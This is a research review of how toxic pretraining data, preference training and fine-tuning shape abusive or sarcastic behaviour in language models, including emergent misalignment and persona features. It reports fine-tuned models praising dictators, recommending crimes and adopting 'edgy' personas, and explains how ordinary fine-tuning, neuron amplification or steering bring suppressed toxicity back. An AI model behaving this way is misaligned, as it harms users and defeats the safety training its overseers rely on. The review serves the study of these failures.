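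To test this in a language model, the researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They gave every version the same amount of C4 and added different amounts of 4chan posts, which made up from 0% to 25% of the data in steps of 5 percentage points. The datasets ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and the researchers trained each version twice.

They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity. One was steering, which meant subtracting the toxicity direction from the model's internal activity while it wrote. They also tried a written instruction to be respectful, fine-tuning on good answers, and training on pairs of better and worse answers. The table compares the model trained without 4chan posts with the one trained on 10% 4chan posts, which gave the best results under steering. The scores come from Perspective and run from 0 to 100.

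| Treatment | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Training on preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

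The 4chan data made the untreated model more toxic, but after every treatment, the model trained with 4chan data was less toxic than the one trained without it. Adding more than 10% 4chan data made the steered models more toxic again, though still less toxic than the steered model trained without it.

Strong steering made both models much worse at predicting ordinary web text, especially the model with 4chan data. That model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it was choosing between, rose from 14 to about 25, while the other model's was 18 after strong steering. Medium steering of the 4chan model did about as much damage as strong steering of the other model. With those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The preference training supports Li and colleagues' argument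 more clearly, because afterwards the two models predicted ordinary text almost equally well and the 4chan model was much less toxic on both tests.

The explanation is less certain than the result. The researchers measured how well simple classifiers could detect toxicity from Olmo-1B's internal activity. Adding 4chan data raised the classifiers' average accuracy by only about one percentage point, although more of them became highly accurate. The 4chan posts also gave the models more text overall, and more informal conversation in particular. A comparison with the same amount of friendly forum chat would help show whether the toxicity itself made the difference.

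Olmo-1B is also tiny by current standards, and 4chan is an unusually blatant source of abuse, so the experiment does not show whether the method would reduce sarcasm or whether 10% would suit a much larger model. The untreated model would be more abusive, which is a serious drawback for developers who release base models.

Longpre and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of Li and colleagues. In both studies, toxic data made base models more toxic and better at recognising toxicity, but only Li and colleagues tested what happened after detoxification. Developers could also keep toxic text and label it during pretraining, then ask the model for non-toxic text later. Li and colleagues tried two versions of this method, which lowered ToxiGen scores to between 19 and 22 but RealToxicityPrompts scores only to between 28 and 30.

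### Models with undisclosed training data

The companies behind the leading chatbots do not publish their training text, but older models give some idea of what it may include. More than 80% of GPT-3's tokens came from Common Crawl, according to Altemir Marinas and colleagues. Longpre and colleagues report that forums, social media and other conversations made up half of the training data for LaMDA and PaLM, two earlier Google models. They noted in 2023 that many prominent developers no longer explained how they chose their data.

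Current commercial models have almost certainly learned from some abusive text. Every web collection in these audits contained some, no filter removed all of it, and books would supply more. The behaviour of base models also suggests this. Mendu and colleagues tested six from Google, Meta and Mistral, which release these models without their full training text. They cut passages from web pages at the point where a harmful continuation seemed most likely, and had the models continue them. The models produced hateful or violent text after about 1% of safe openings and 65% of toxic ones. The 65% is probably too high, because the judge read each toxic opening together with its continuation and may have reacted to the opening.

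Outsiders have a much harder time inferring how much abusive text a company used. Alignment training and output filters can hide what a model learned from, so a polite chatbot may have been trained on very hostile text. In Li and colleagues' experiment, anyone who saw only the outputs after preference training would probably have guessed that the model whose training data included 4chan had the cleaner training text. Outsiders also cannot tell which documents taught a commercial model to be sarcastic, although a developer with access to the training text can trace sarcastic and villainous features back to web documents.

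Searchable indexes could make outside audits practical. Altemir Marinas and colleagues indexed about 1.5 terabytes of Italian, German, Swiss German and French text from FineWeb-2, a multilingual successor to FineWeb, and their searches took less than two seconds. A company could let auditors search such an index without handing over the whole collection. Auditors could count slurs and explicit threats fairly easily, but they would struggle to find implied insults.

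## Does alignment training remove the abusive voice or only suppress it?

Alignment training mostly suppresses the abusive voice. It makes abusive replies much less likely, but researchers who have looked inside trained models have usually found that the ability to write them remains. A hostile context, a small internal change or further fine-tuning can bring it out again. Some evidence from 2026 suggests that alignment training also reorganises this ability inside the model, which goes beyond hiding it but does not remove it.

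### What preference training does to a reply's probability

The part of alignment training that acts most directly on unwanted replies is preference training. In the usual method, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) summarise in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developers use people's choices between pairs of replies to train a second model, the reward model, which gives higher scores to the kind of reply people chose. They then adjust the language model to maximise:

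average reward − β × divergence from the original model

The divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL) measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original model's, and β sets the penalty for moving them. According to Rafailov and colleagues, developers want a penalty because the reward model is accurate only for text like the text it learned from, and because the language model may otherwise end up repeating a few high-scoring answers. Developers have usually already fine-tuned the "original model" on good answers, so it starts out more civil than a base model.

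This objective has an exact solution. The ideal trained model gives each reply the probability

original probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is the sum of the top line over all possible replies, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so no reply that was possible before training becomes impossible. The reverse also holds, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out: a reply with zero probability in the original model stays at zero. That case hardly matters here, because a language model gives every token at least a tiny probability.

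Suppose every civil reply on the baking forum gets the same reward, and every abusive reply gets 5β less. Training then divides the odds of abuse by exp(5), or about 148.

| Context | Chance of abuse before | Chance of abuse after |
|---|---|---|
| A civil question about a flat loaf | 1% | about 0.007% |
| A hostile thread | 60% | about 1% |

After a civil question, the trained model would write about one abusive reply in 15,000. In the hostile thread it would write one in 100, the same rate as the original model after a civil question. Training divided the odds of an abusive reply by the same number in both contexts, but the odds were much higher to begin with in the hostile thread.

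The example assumes that training reaches the exact solution, but *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that many practical methods optimise something that only approximates the objective. The example also assumes that the reward gap is the same in both contexts. If the human comparisons mostly covered replies to civil messages, the reward model might separate civil from abusive replies less sharply in a quarrel. With a gap of 2β in the hostile thread, the chance of abuse there would fall only to 17%. Developers who included many quarrels in the training data might get a larger gap.

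The choice of 5β is also arbitrary, and the formula allows much stronger suppression. In the standard model of preferences, a person prefers one reply to another with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)). If β is 0.1, a gap of 5β means that people prefer the civil reply only 62% of the time. If they preferred it 99% of the time, the gap would be about 46β, and exact training would divide the odds of abuse by roughly 10^20. Abuse would then be possible only in theory, even in the hostile thread. The formula explains why some abuse can remain, but real models are far less civil than this, so the amount that remains probably depends on the imperfections of real training.

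Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. They rearranged the formula so that developers can train on the pairs directly, making the preferred reply more likely than it was in the original model and the rejected one less likely. Because DPO is simple and lets researchers compare the model before and after training, it has been useful for studying what preference training changes.

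### What changes inside a small model

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) made such a comparison in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, using GPT-2 medium, a base model with 355 million parameters. Each of its 24 layers contains 4,096 neurons of the kind they studied. Each neuron responds to a particular pattern in the model's internal activity by adding a fixed direction to that activity, which makes certain words more likely. For one neuron, these words included "idiots", "stupid" and "smug", and for another they included "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

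To train the model with DPO, the researchers made 24,576 pairs of continuations for Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, one continuation was ordinary and the other had been steered towards toxicity. The model stopped improving after about 6,000 pairs. On 1,199 prompts that tend to draw extremely toxic text, its average Perspective toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

DPO barely changed the model's parameters and left the directions that the toxic neurons add almost identical. But many tiny changes in earlier layers shifted the model's internal activity, so the toxic neurons detected their patterns less often. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text rather than removed it. To test this, they made seven toxic neurons in the trained model ten times as sensitive. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, and the model still predicted ordinary text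 as well as before.

The close match with the original 0.453 is probably partly a coincidence, since amplifying the same neurons would presumably have made the original GPT-2 more toxic too. But the test does show that the mechanism for producing toxic text still worked after DPO. If DPO had removed it, making seven neurons more sensitive should not have restored so much toxicity.

A later paper, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), kept the conclusion but revised the explanation. The researchers repeated the DPO training on GPT-2 medium and three larger models: Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They then set only the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to the activity levels they had after DPO. This reproduced 24% of the drop in toxicity in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma, so quieter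 toxic neurons explain only part of the drop.

The rest came from small shifts across the network. A little over half of the neurons moved the model's activity away from toxicity after DPO and the others moved it towards toxicity, so the improvement was the difference between two large opposing effects. Some of the helpful neurons promoted the opposite of insults more, rather than promoting insults less. Yang and colleagues imitated DPO without training by changing the activity of 55% of the neurons by just 1%. This lowered toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, but it also somewhat reduced the quality of the text.

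They describe the harmful abilities as "merely thinly masked" and suggest that small disruptions anywhere in the network could expose them. That is a reasonable inference from how widely the changes are distributed, although a random disturbance might just as easily make the model less harmful. Both studies also trained base models on one narrow set of artificial pairs. A commercial chat model goes through far more alignment training, on far more varied conversations, which could have a deeper effect.

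### Base models against their instruction-tuned versions

A simpler approach is to compare a base model with the instruction-tuned version that its developer released. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* did this for two pairs of models. It used toxic and non-toxic prompts from a collection called DecodingTrust and scored the output with Perspective.

| Model | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts |
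|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 20.33% | 98.75% | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2.58% | 62.79% | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 21.67% | 99.50% | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 4.67% | 79.26% | 0.19 | 0.66 |

The toxicity probability figures are probably the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic output, which is the usual measure. The paper describes them as average scores, but an average of 98.75% is impossible because it would exceed the expected maximum of 0.84.

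On that reading, instruction tuning made Llama about eight times less likely to produce something toxic after a non-toxic prompt, but only about a third less likely after a toxic one. Mistral shows the same pattern. The formula predicts roughly this, since the same downward push leaves more abuse where there was more to begin with. The table cannot show whether the push was equally strong in both contexts, because it does not give the rate for single outputs.

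The Mistral figures also suggest that some of the improvement has little to do with teaching a model to avoid harm. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) says that Mistral 7B Instruct had no explicit alignment training to avoid harm. If the two papers used the same version, learning to answer as an assistant was enough to cut the figure for non-toxic prompts from 21.67% to 4.67%.

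Instruction-tuned models still produce toxic text, but not because they fail to recognise it. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (Zhang, Jiang and Zou, 2026) tested how well models could tell toxic sentences in the ToxiGen dataset from harmless ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.734 as a base model and 0.995 after instruction tuning. When prompted with ToxiGen sentences, however, the instruction-tuned model gave toxic outputs 39.5% of the time. The rates for three other instruction-tuned models were between 33.7% and 38.3%.

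Zhang and colleagues then had each model rewrite its own toxic outputs and used the pairs for another round of DPO. The share of toxic outputs fell to between 8% and 21.5%, depending on the model. Each model's most toxic output still scored above 0.9, so further training made extreme text rarer without eliminating it. The test and training prompts came from the same collection, so the gain might be smaller on unfamiliar material.

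All of these prompts, like those in RealToxicityPrompts, were passages for the model to continue, so the results show little about how often an instruction-tuned model would insult someone who asked for something ordinary, such as a recipe.

### How ordinary fine-tuning weakens the suppression

Companies often fine-tune a chat model, for example to answer customers in a house style. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that this can undo some of the alignment training even when the new examples are harmless. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions and answers, and both models then gave more harmful responses. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) summarises this result. Other researchers saw the same effect in Llama-2-7b-Chat after fine-tuning it on primary-school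 arithmetic problems.

Fraser and colleagues tested two newer models, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned each on 14,624 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, none of them related to safety, and then sent it 440 unsafe requests, including requests for insults, threats and obscenities. In every case, fine-tuning substantially increased the share of requests the model fulfilled. The size of the increase depended partly on chance, since versions of Llama that differed only in the random order and starting values of their training fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests after four passes through the Dolly data.

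Some answers counted as fulfilling a request without being abusive. When a user asked for insults to use on a mother-in-law at dinner, the fine-tuned Llama gave a gloomy remark about the economy, which scored 0.04 on Perspective. The fine-tuned Mistral wrote a list of crude insults that scored 0.90. Both counted as fulfilling the request. Among the hate-speech requests that the models fulfilled, fine-tuning clearly raised the average and maximum toxicity of Mistral's answers but changed Llama's much less.

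The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but the model names it gives are the ones Meta and Mistral use for the base versions. If the researchers used the base versions, part of the increase would come from the models learning to follow requests at all, rather than from a loss of alignment. One of their checks fits either explanation. When they fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the same questions, it was much less harmful than the versions trained on human answers. That rules out the fine-tuning process itself as the main cause, but a base model would also learn little about following requests from its own answers.

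Other studies also support the overall finding. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found the same erosion in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B after fine-tuning on Alpaca. The reasoning models that Kini and colleagues tested are another example, since fine-tuning on written-out reasoning more than doubled their toxicity score after toxic openings.

*DataShield* (2026), a paper on filtering out the harmless-looking examples that do the most damage, examined why this happens by comparing the internal activity of Llama 3 8B on harmful and harmless requests before and after harmless fine-tuning. The two kinds of request remained clearly separate, so the model could still tell them apart, but its tendency to comply had increased. This makes sense if nearly every example in the new data shows an assistant doing what the user asked. Such data doesn't teach insults,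 but a model that can already write them may now do so on request.

Most of this evidence therefore concerns abuse that someone asked for. A baking company that fine-tuned a chatbot on its recipes might find it more willing to write a cruel poem about a rival baker when asked, but these experiments do not show that it would start insulting customers unprompted. Fine-tuning on narrow sets of bad examples can have that broader effect, but this is a separate phenomenon known as emergent misalignment.

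The company that hosts a model can also limit the damage. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, it fulfilled fewer unsafe requests than before. They suspect that OpenAI added safeguards to the service, which protect users but make it impossible to tell what the fine-tuning itself did.

### Is there evidence of deeper change?

The strongest evidence that alignment training changes more than a model's surface behavior comes from Orgad and colleagues. They looked for parameters that a model needs to comply with harmful requests but not to do ordinary tasks. They estimated how much setting each parameter to zero would reduce the likelihood of a harmful answer. They then set those with the largest estimated effect to zero, except any that also mattered for harmless instructions.

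Models gave far fewer harmful answers after the researchers removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of their parameters, which is 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. This held even against strong jailbreaks. When the researchers also disabled a model's ability to refuse, it often produced incoherent text instead of a harmful answer. The models kept most of their general abilities but refused some harmless requests. Parameters the researchers found using requests for malicious software also mattered for hate speech, so different kinds of harmful answer rely on some of the same parameters.

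This separation was much clearer in aligned models than in base models, and stronger in larger models. Orgad and colleagues tracked it through the training of OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers saved copies at each stage. After pretraining and fine-tuning on good answers, the separation largely disappeared once the researchers disabled refusals. It persisted from the preference training (DPO) stage onwards. Preference training therefore seems to concentrate the ability to write harmful answers in a small set of parameters, as well as teaching the model to refuse. The researchers acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could separate the effect of alignment from that of additional training in general.

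This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that the effects of DPO are spread throughout the network, because the two studies measured different things. Changes throughout a network can still leave one ability dependent on a few parameters. Orgad and colleagues also used different models, which were chat models with full alignment training. If separation grows with scale, the experiments on GPT-2 may understate how much preference training changes a large model.

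However, alignment training only concentrated the ability in those parameters and left them in place. The researchers removed them, and when they then fine-tuned the altered models on harmful examples, the ability largely returned. In some cases the models recovered only the form of a harmful answer, without usable content. This is reassuring for malicious software, which has to work to do damage, but less so for abuse, because text with the form of an insult is usually an insult. The tests covered hate speech but not sarcasm or mockery, so nobody knows whether implied insults depend on the same parameters.

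Other methods might change more of what a model has learned. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes one that estimates how training data influence a model's toxicity, then uses those estimates to guide further training on ordinary web text. It reduced toxicity in small base models with about 400 million additional tokens and had little effect on fluency. But a lower toxicity score alone doesn't show whether training removed the toxic behavior or only suppressed it, since DPO also lowered the score in GPT-2 while leaving the toxic neurons intact.

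A better test would measure how easily the ability comes back. Researchers could take two models of the same size, one with alignment training and one pretrained on text with almost no abuse, and fine-tune both on a small number of abusive examples. If the aligned model became abusive after far fewer examples, it must have kept most of its earlier ability. Without that comparison, a return to abuse after fine-tuning is ambiguous, because the examples could have taught the model to be abusive instead of uncovering an ability it already had.

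## How can fine-tuning on unrelated data bring out a mocking or toxic character?

Fine-tuning a chat model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Researchers found that features linked to villains and sarcasm were more active inside these models, and that turning up some of those features in an ordinary chat model produced similar answers. There is less evidence that misaligned models mock or insult people, mainly because the tests measure harmful intent and don't count harmless sarcasm.

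### From insecure code to praise for dictators

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the resulting model praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about other subjects. It gave such answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected and 6% of the time on a set of 48 that they had fixed in advance.

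A second version of the experiment used nearly the same code but presented it as material for a security course, and the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. The model seems to have learned from what the code implied about its writer. Flawed code in reply to an ordinary request suggests a careless or malicious programmer, but a helpful expert would write such code for a course.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) showed that fine-tuning on bad advice has the same effect. The OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. An obviously wrong answer about baking might be to revive a sluggish sourdough starter in the microwave. When asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on wrong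 advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Fine-tuning on correct advice did not have this effect.

The researchers tested each model with 44 questions. Most ask for advice or opinions and could draw a harmful answer, while only about two are idle chat, such as "hey I feel bored". An insult in reply to that would count as unprompted abuse, even though the fine-tuning had made it more likely.

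A model can become broadly misaligned even without malicious text to imitate. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model. The model wrote its own answers, and a second model rewarded the inaccurate ones. o3-mini became broadly misaligned, and in its written reasoning it sometimes mentioned playing a different character, such as a "bad boy persona" or an "edgy persona".

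### Finding what changed inside GPT-4o

To find out what the bad advice had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into features. It approximates the activity at each token, *h*, as a sum:

*h* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is the direction of one feature, each *a* is how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant. Training makes the sum match the real activity as closely as possible while allowing only a few features to be active at once. The researchers' version had 2.1 million features and used at most 64 of them for any one token. This limit tends to make features specialise, so people can often guess what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most.

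They trained the autoencoder on the base version of GPT-4o, using ordinary pretraining text. Any feature it found therefore existed before alignment training and before the bad advice. They then searched for the features behind the misbehaviour in four steps:

1. They ran GPT-4o on the 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and calculated how much the average activity of each feature had changed.
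2. They ranked the features by their average increase across nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features, by adding a multiple of its direction to the activity at every token (*h* + *αd*). For the 40 features that produced the most malicious answers, they looked for the largest *α* that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They kept the ten features with the strongest effect.
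4. They subtracted the same directions in the misaligned models, to see whether this made the answers less malicious, and read the texts that activated each feature most.

The third step tests for causation, since a feature might become more active after fine-tuning only because the model now writes more villainous text. If adding the feature to the original model produces malicious answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model reduces them, the feature probably helps cause the behaviour.

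### A villain and several mockers

Six of the ten features have something to do with sarcasm, three of them directly.

| Feature | Text that activates it | Linked to sarcasm? |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | Toxic speech, often by morally questionable characters | No |
| Sarcastic advice | Satirical bad advice | Directly |
| Sarcasm and satire | Reports of sarcastic remarks | Directly |
| Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic characters and comic exchanges | Directly |
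| "What not to do" | The opposite of common sense, told sarcastically | Loosely |
| Understatement | Events played down in fiction | Loosely |
| Scathing review | Snarky reviews of entertainment and other experiences | Loosely |
| Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction | No |
| Miscellaneous fiction | Narrative in mixed genres | No |
| First-person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue | No |

The toxic persona feature had the strongest effect, making GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain when it was turned up. The model asked for control over everyone's lives when offered one wish, and called the followers "dumbasses" when it designed a religion. It showed a lot of contempt for people in general, but it did not bait the person asking in the published examples. The feature also activates strongly on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards) that tell the model to play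 a character without rules, and more weakly on other kinds.

The sarcasm features are closer to trolling. One text that strongly activates the "sarcastic advice" feature gives executives mock tips on creating a hostile workplace, and the "scathing review" feature promotes words such as "pathetic" and "dreadful". In logs of real chats, the three main sarcasm features respond most to instructions to be sarcastic. Fine-tuning on bad advice therefore made some of the same features activate more strongly, even though nobody had asked for sarcasm.

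Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more satirical or absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and their "sarcasm in fiction" feature was more active. The obviously wrong advice was often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. Subtly wrong advice tended to activate the "understatement" feature instead. The comparison used only one training run per dataset, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

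These models may have inferred from the absurd advice that the assistant was joking. But GPT-4o wrote the advice on request and may have made some of it satirical, in which case the fine-tuned models could simply have copied the style. The ranking in the second step may also have favoured sarcasm, because eight of the nine models chosen for it had learned from obviously wrong advice.

### Why a joke does not count as misaligned

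The main score in Wang and colleagues' study measures how evil a model's answers are, not how sarcastic they are. A grading model rated each answer from 1 to 5, and answers rated 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. The grader put obviously sarcastic, satirical or absurd answers in a separate category unless they were also harmful, and the researchers treated that category as incoherent. The grader's instructions list racist and sexist statements, illegal advice and fantasies of domination as evil, but they don't mention ordinary insults.

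Suppose 20 of a model's 100 answers are malicious, 30 are harmlessly sarcastic and 50 are polite. The researchers say they drew new answers to replace incoherent ones. If they replaced all 30 sarcastic answers this way, the score would be about 20 out of 70, or 29%. It would be the same if those 30 answers had been gibberish, so readers couldn't tell from the score how often the model mocked people.

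The same rule may affect two other results. Models trained on subtly wrong advice had slightly higher misalignment scores than those trained on obviously wrong advice, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the second group gave more satirical answers, which the score leaves out. The rule could also have limited the steering tests. If sarcastic answers counted towards the 10% limit on incoherence, the researchers would have had to stop strengthening a sarcasm feature just as it began to produce sarcasm.

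The grader also sometimes failed to recognise jokes. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on ordinary Python code written by people advised a user with a trespassing neighbour to ask politely, then put up a sign, then urinate on the lawn every morning "to assert dominance". The grader classified this answer as misaligned.

### A warning at 5% and a quick repair

The toxic persona feature also worked as an early warning. It was clearly more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The sarcasm features were less useful for detecting bad data, but a developer who watched only the toxic persona feature could miss a change that made a model more sarcastic but not more malicious.

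Fine-tuning on good examples reversed most of the misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples in each. They report a total of 120 examples, although 35 steps of four would be 140, and a table elsewhere in the paper lists 200. Afterward, 0.1% of the model's answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned.

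The repair was less complete on a wider set of tests, where some kinds of bad behaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. After training on health advice, the toxic persona feature also stayed more active than it was originally. The researchers suggest that good examples from another field may mainly suppress the broad misbehaviour, whereas examples from the same field do more to undo the original training.

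### Which sarcasm features mattered in open models?

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on four openly available chat models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on harmful medical, legal or security answers written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compared it with a version trained on good answers in the same field. This excludes changes caused only by the subject matter.

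Each model answered each of eight questions 30 times. An answer counted as misaligned if another model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment with human values and above 50 for coherence. Models trained on harmful answers gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.42% (one answer in 240) for models trained on good answers.

Features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active in all four models, while features for refusal, safety and the assistant's identity became less active. The researchers then amplified about 30 features in each model and recorded the highest misalignment rate they could reach while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less.

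| Model | After harmful fine-tuning | Strongest feature turned up | Sarcasm or parody feature turned up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 25–35% | 62% (harmful jailbreak persona) | 11% (sarcastic asides) |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 17–28% | about 35% (moralising about gender) | 10% (sarcastic praise) |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 23–27% | 25% (propagandistic praise) | 9% (irreverent parody) |
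| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 21–27% | 16% (ruthless strategist) | 10% (exaggerated sarcastic praise) |

So each model had at least one sarcasm or parody feature that could cause misaligned answers, but none of these features was the strongest. The 62% comes from a feature that responds to attempts to make the assistant "uncensored" or "evil". Turning up this feature made Gemma 3 call itself a harmful assistant and propose cruel plans in cynical language, sometimes with a note that they were hypothetical.

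The sarcasm features stand out more when features are ranked by how much fine-tuning increased their activity. In Gemma 2, "sarcastic praise" ranked fourth or fifth of about 131,000 features, whichever harmful dataset was used. In Gemma 3, the sarcasm feature ranked between 24th and 32nd, well above the jailbreak feature, which ranked between 87th and 120th. These models were trained on subtly harmful answers, after the overtly harmful ones had been removed from the datasets. Cartoonish training data therefore cannot be the only reason that sarcasm features become more active.

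Turning down the sarcasm features also reduced misalignment. In Qwen, subtracting the "exaggerated sarcastic praise" feature cut misaligned answers from 21% to 5% after the legal training and from 27% to 12% after the security training. Subtracting any of the other four Qwen features that caused misalignment had a smaller effect in both cases. In Gemma 3, subtracting the sarcasm feature made much less difference, reducing the rate from 35% to 23% after the medical training.

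As in the OpenAI study, these percentages count harmful answers rather than sarcastic ones. A reply that correctly explained why a loaf was flat but called the baker a genius for skipping the yeast would probably score above 30 for alignment. Nobody counted the sarcastic answers, and turning up a sarcasm feature may have produced them in many more than 11% of cases.

### How much did the researchers' choices matter?

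Vetter and colleagues hand-picked the features they steered, using descriptions mostly written by language models, and looked for a sarcastic or mocking tone, among other things. The presence of sarcasm on their list therefore does not independently confirm the OpenAI result. Wang and colleagues had chosen their ten features by the effect of steering and interpreted them afterwards, so the prominence of sarcasm there is harder to attribute to the researchers' expectations.

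In the open models, the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each case mostly dealt with things such as conversation structure, prompt layout or particular words, which have no obvious connection with character. A feature's rank also did not predict how much misalignment it caused. Saying that these models "became sarcastic" or "became evil" therefore describes only a small part of what changed.

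The hand-picked features did have more effect than random ones, however. Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 random features per model from the same top 200. In the three models for which they give averages, the misalignment rate was 0.06% to 0.20% with random features, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% with the chosen ones. Across all four models, about one in five of the chosen features caused misalignment, so menacing descriptions helped identify such features but were often wrong.

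### Training on the web pages behind the features

If a model learned these characters from the web, web pages about them might be enough to bring them out again. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated 23 of the harmful features. Pages for the villain features described dark fictional characters, domination and abuse. Pages for the sarcasm features covered many topics but shared a tone of irony, mockery and cynical criticism. Many of the top pages were political or moral opinion pieces from blogs, or descriptions of characters on fan sites.

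Training on the pages made 21 of the 23 features more active, as expected, but it did not reliably produce the behaviour. The researchers selected 1,000 pages for each of three features, removed the web clutter, added a suitable question to each page and fine-tuned the models on the results. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a run where 32% of the answers were incoherent.

Training on 1,000 new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote, using the same pages only for inspiration, worked better. This training raised the misalignment rate to as much as 10.8%, with 5% of answers incoherent. The method also worked when the pages came from a search of a different model's features.

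Vetter and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini write examples inspired by random web pages, which led to less misalignment. They conclude that the content of the selected pages accounts for most of the effect. The Gemma 3 results fit this conclusion, with a misalignment rate of 10.4% for the selected pages and 4.0% for random ones. But in Gemma 2, the rates at the same training speed were 6.3% and 3.8%, so more than half of the effect appeared even with random pages.

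The OpenAI researchers got a different result when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed code and wrong mathematics written by people. The toxic persona feature hardly became more active, and less than 1% of answers were misaligned as long as the model stayed coherent.

All the text datasets known to cause emergent misalignment came from language models. One possible reason is that such text already has the form of an assistant's answer, so training on it teaches the model that the assistant behaves badly, whereas a web page about a villain teaches only that villains exist, which the model has already learned. Vetter and colleagues could not separate the effect of this format from the effects of other peculiarities of machine-written text, and suggest testing question-and-answer pairs written by people.

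Human-written text can make a model hostile in other circumstances, as it did with GPT-4chan, a base model trained to continue forum threads. But Vetter and colleagues used only about a thousand documents, and they were trying to change how an assistant answered questions.

### Why would a character spread to other subjects?

Wang and colleagues suggest that strengthening an existing character is an easy way for a model to fit the training data. Suppose that GPT-4o answers baking questions as a helpful expert 99.9% of the time and as a sarcastic joker 0.1% of the time. The joker recommends microwaving the starter in half of its answers, and the expert does so in one in 1,000. GPT-4o then gives this bad advice about 0.15% of the time. The training is meant to make the advice more likely, and raising the joker's share to 50% would increase its probability to about 25%.

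After fine-tuning on bad baking advice, the model also answers questions about money and boredom as the joker. Using the joker only for baking questions would fit the data equally well, but the model would then have to learn when to switch back to the expert, and nothing in the dataset trains it to do that.

A test on GPT-4o without any fine-tuning supports the first part of this account. Turning up the toxic persona feature made the wrong answers in every bad-advice dataset more probable and the answers in almost all the good-advice datasets less probable. The feature therefore helps a model predict bad advice, so training on bad advice would tend to strengthen it.

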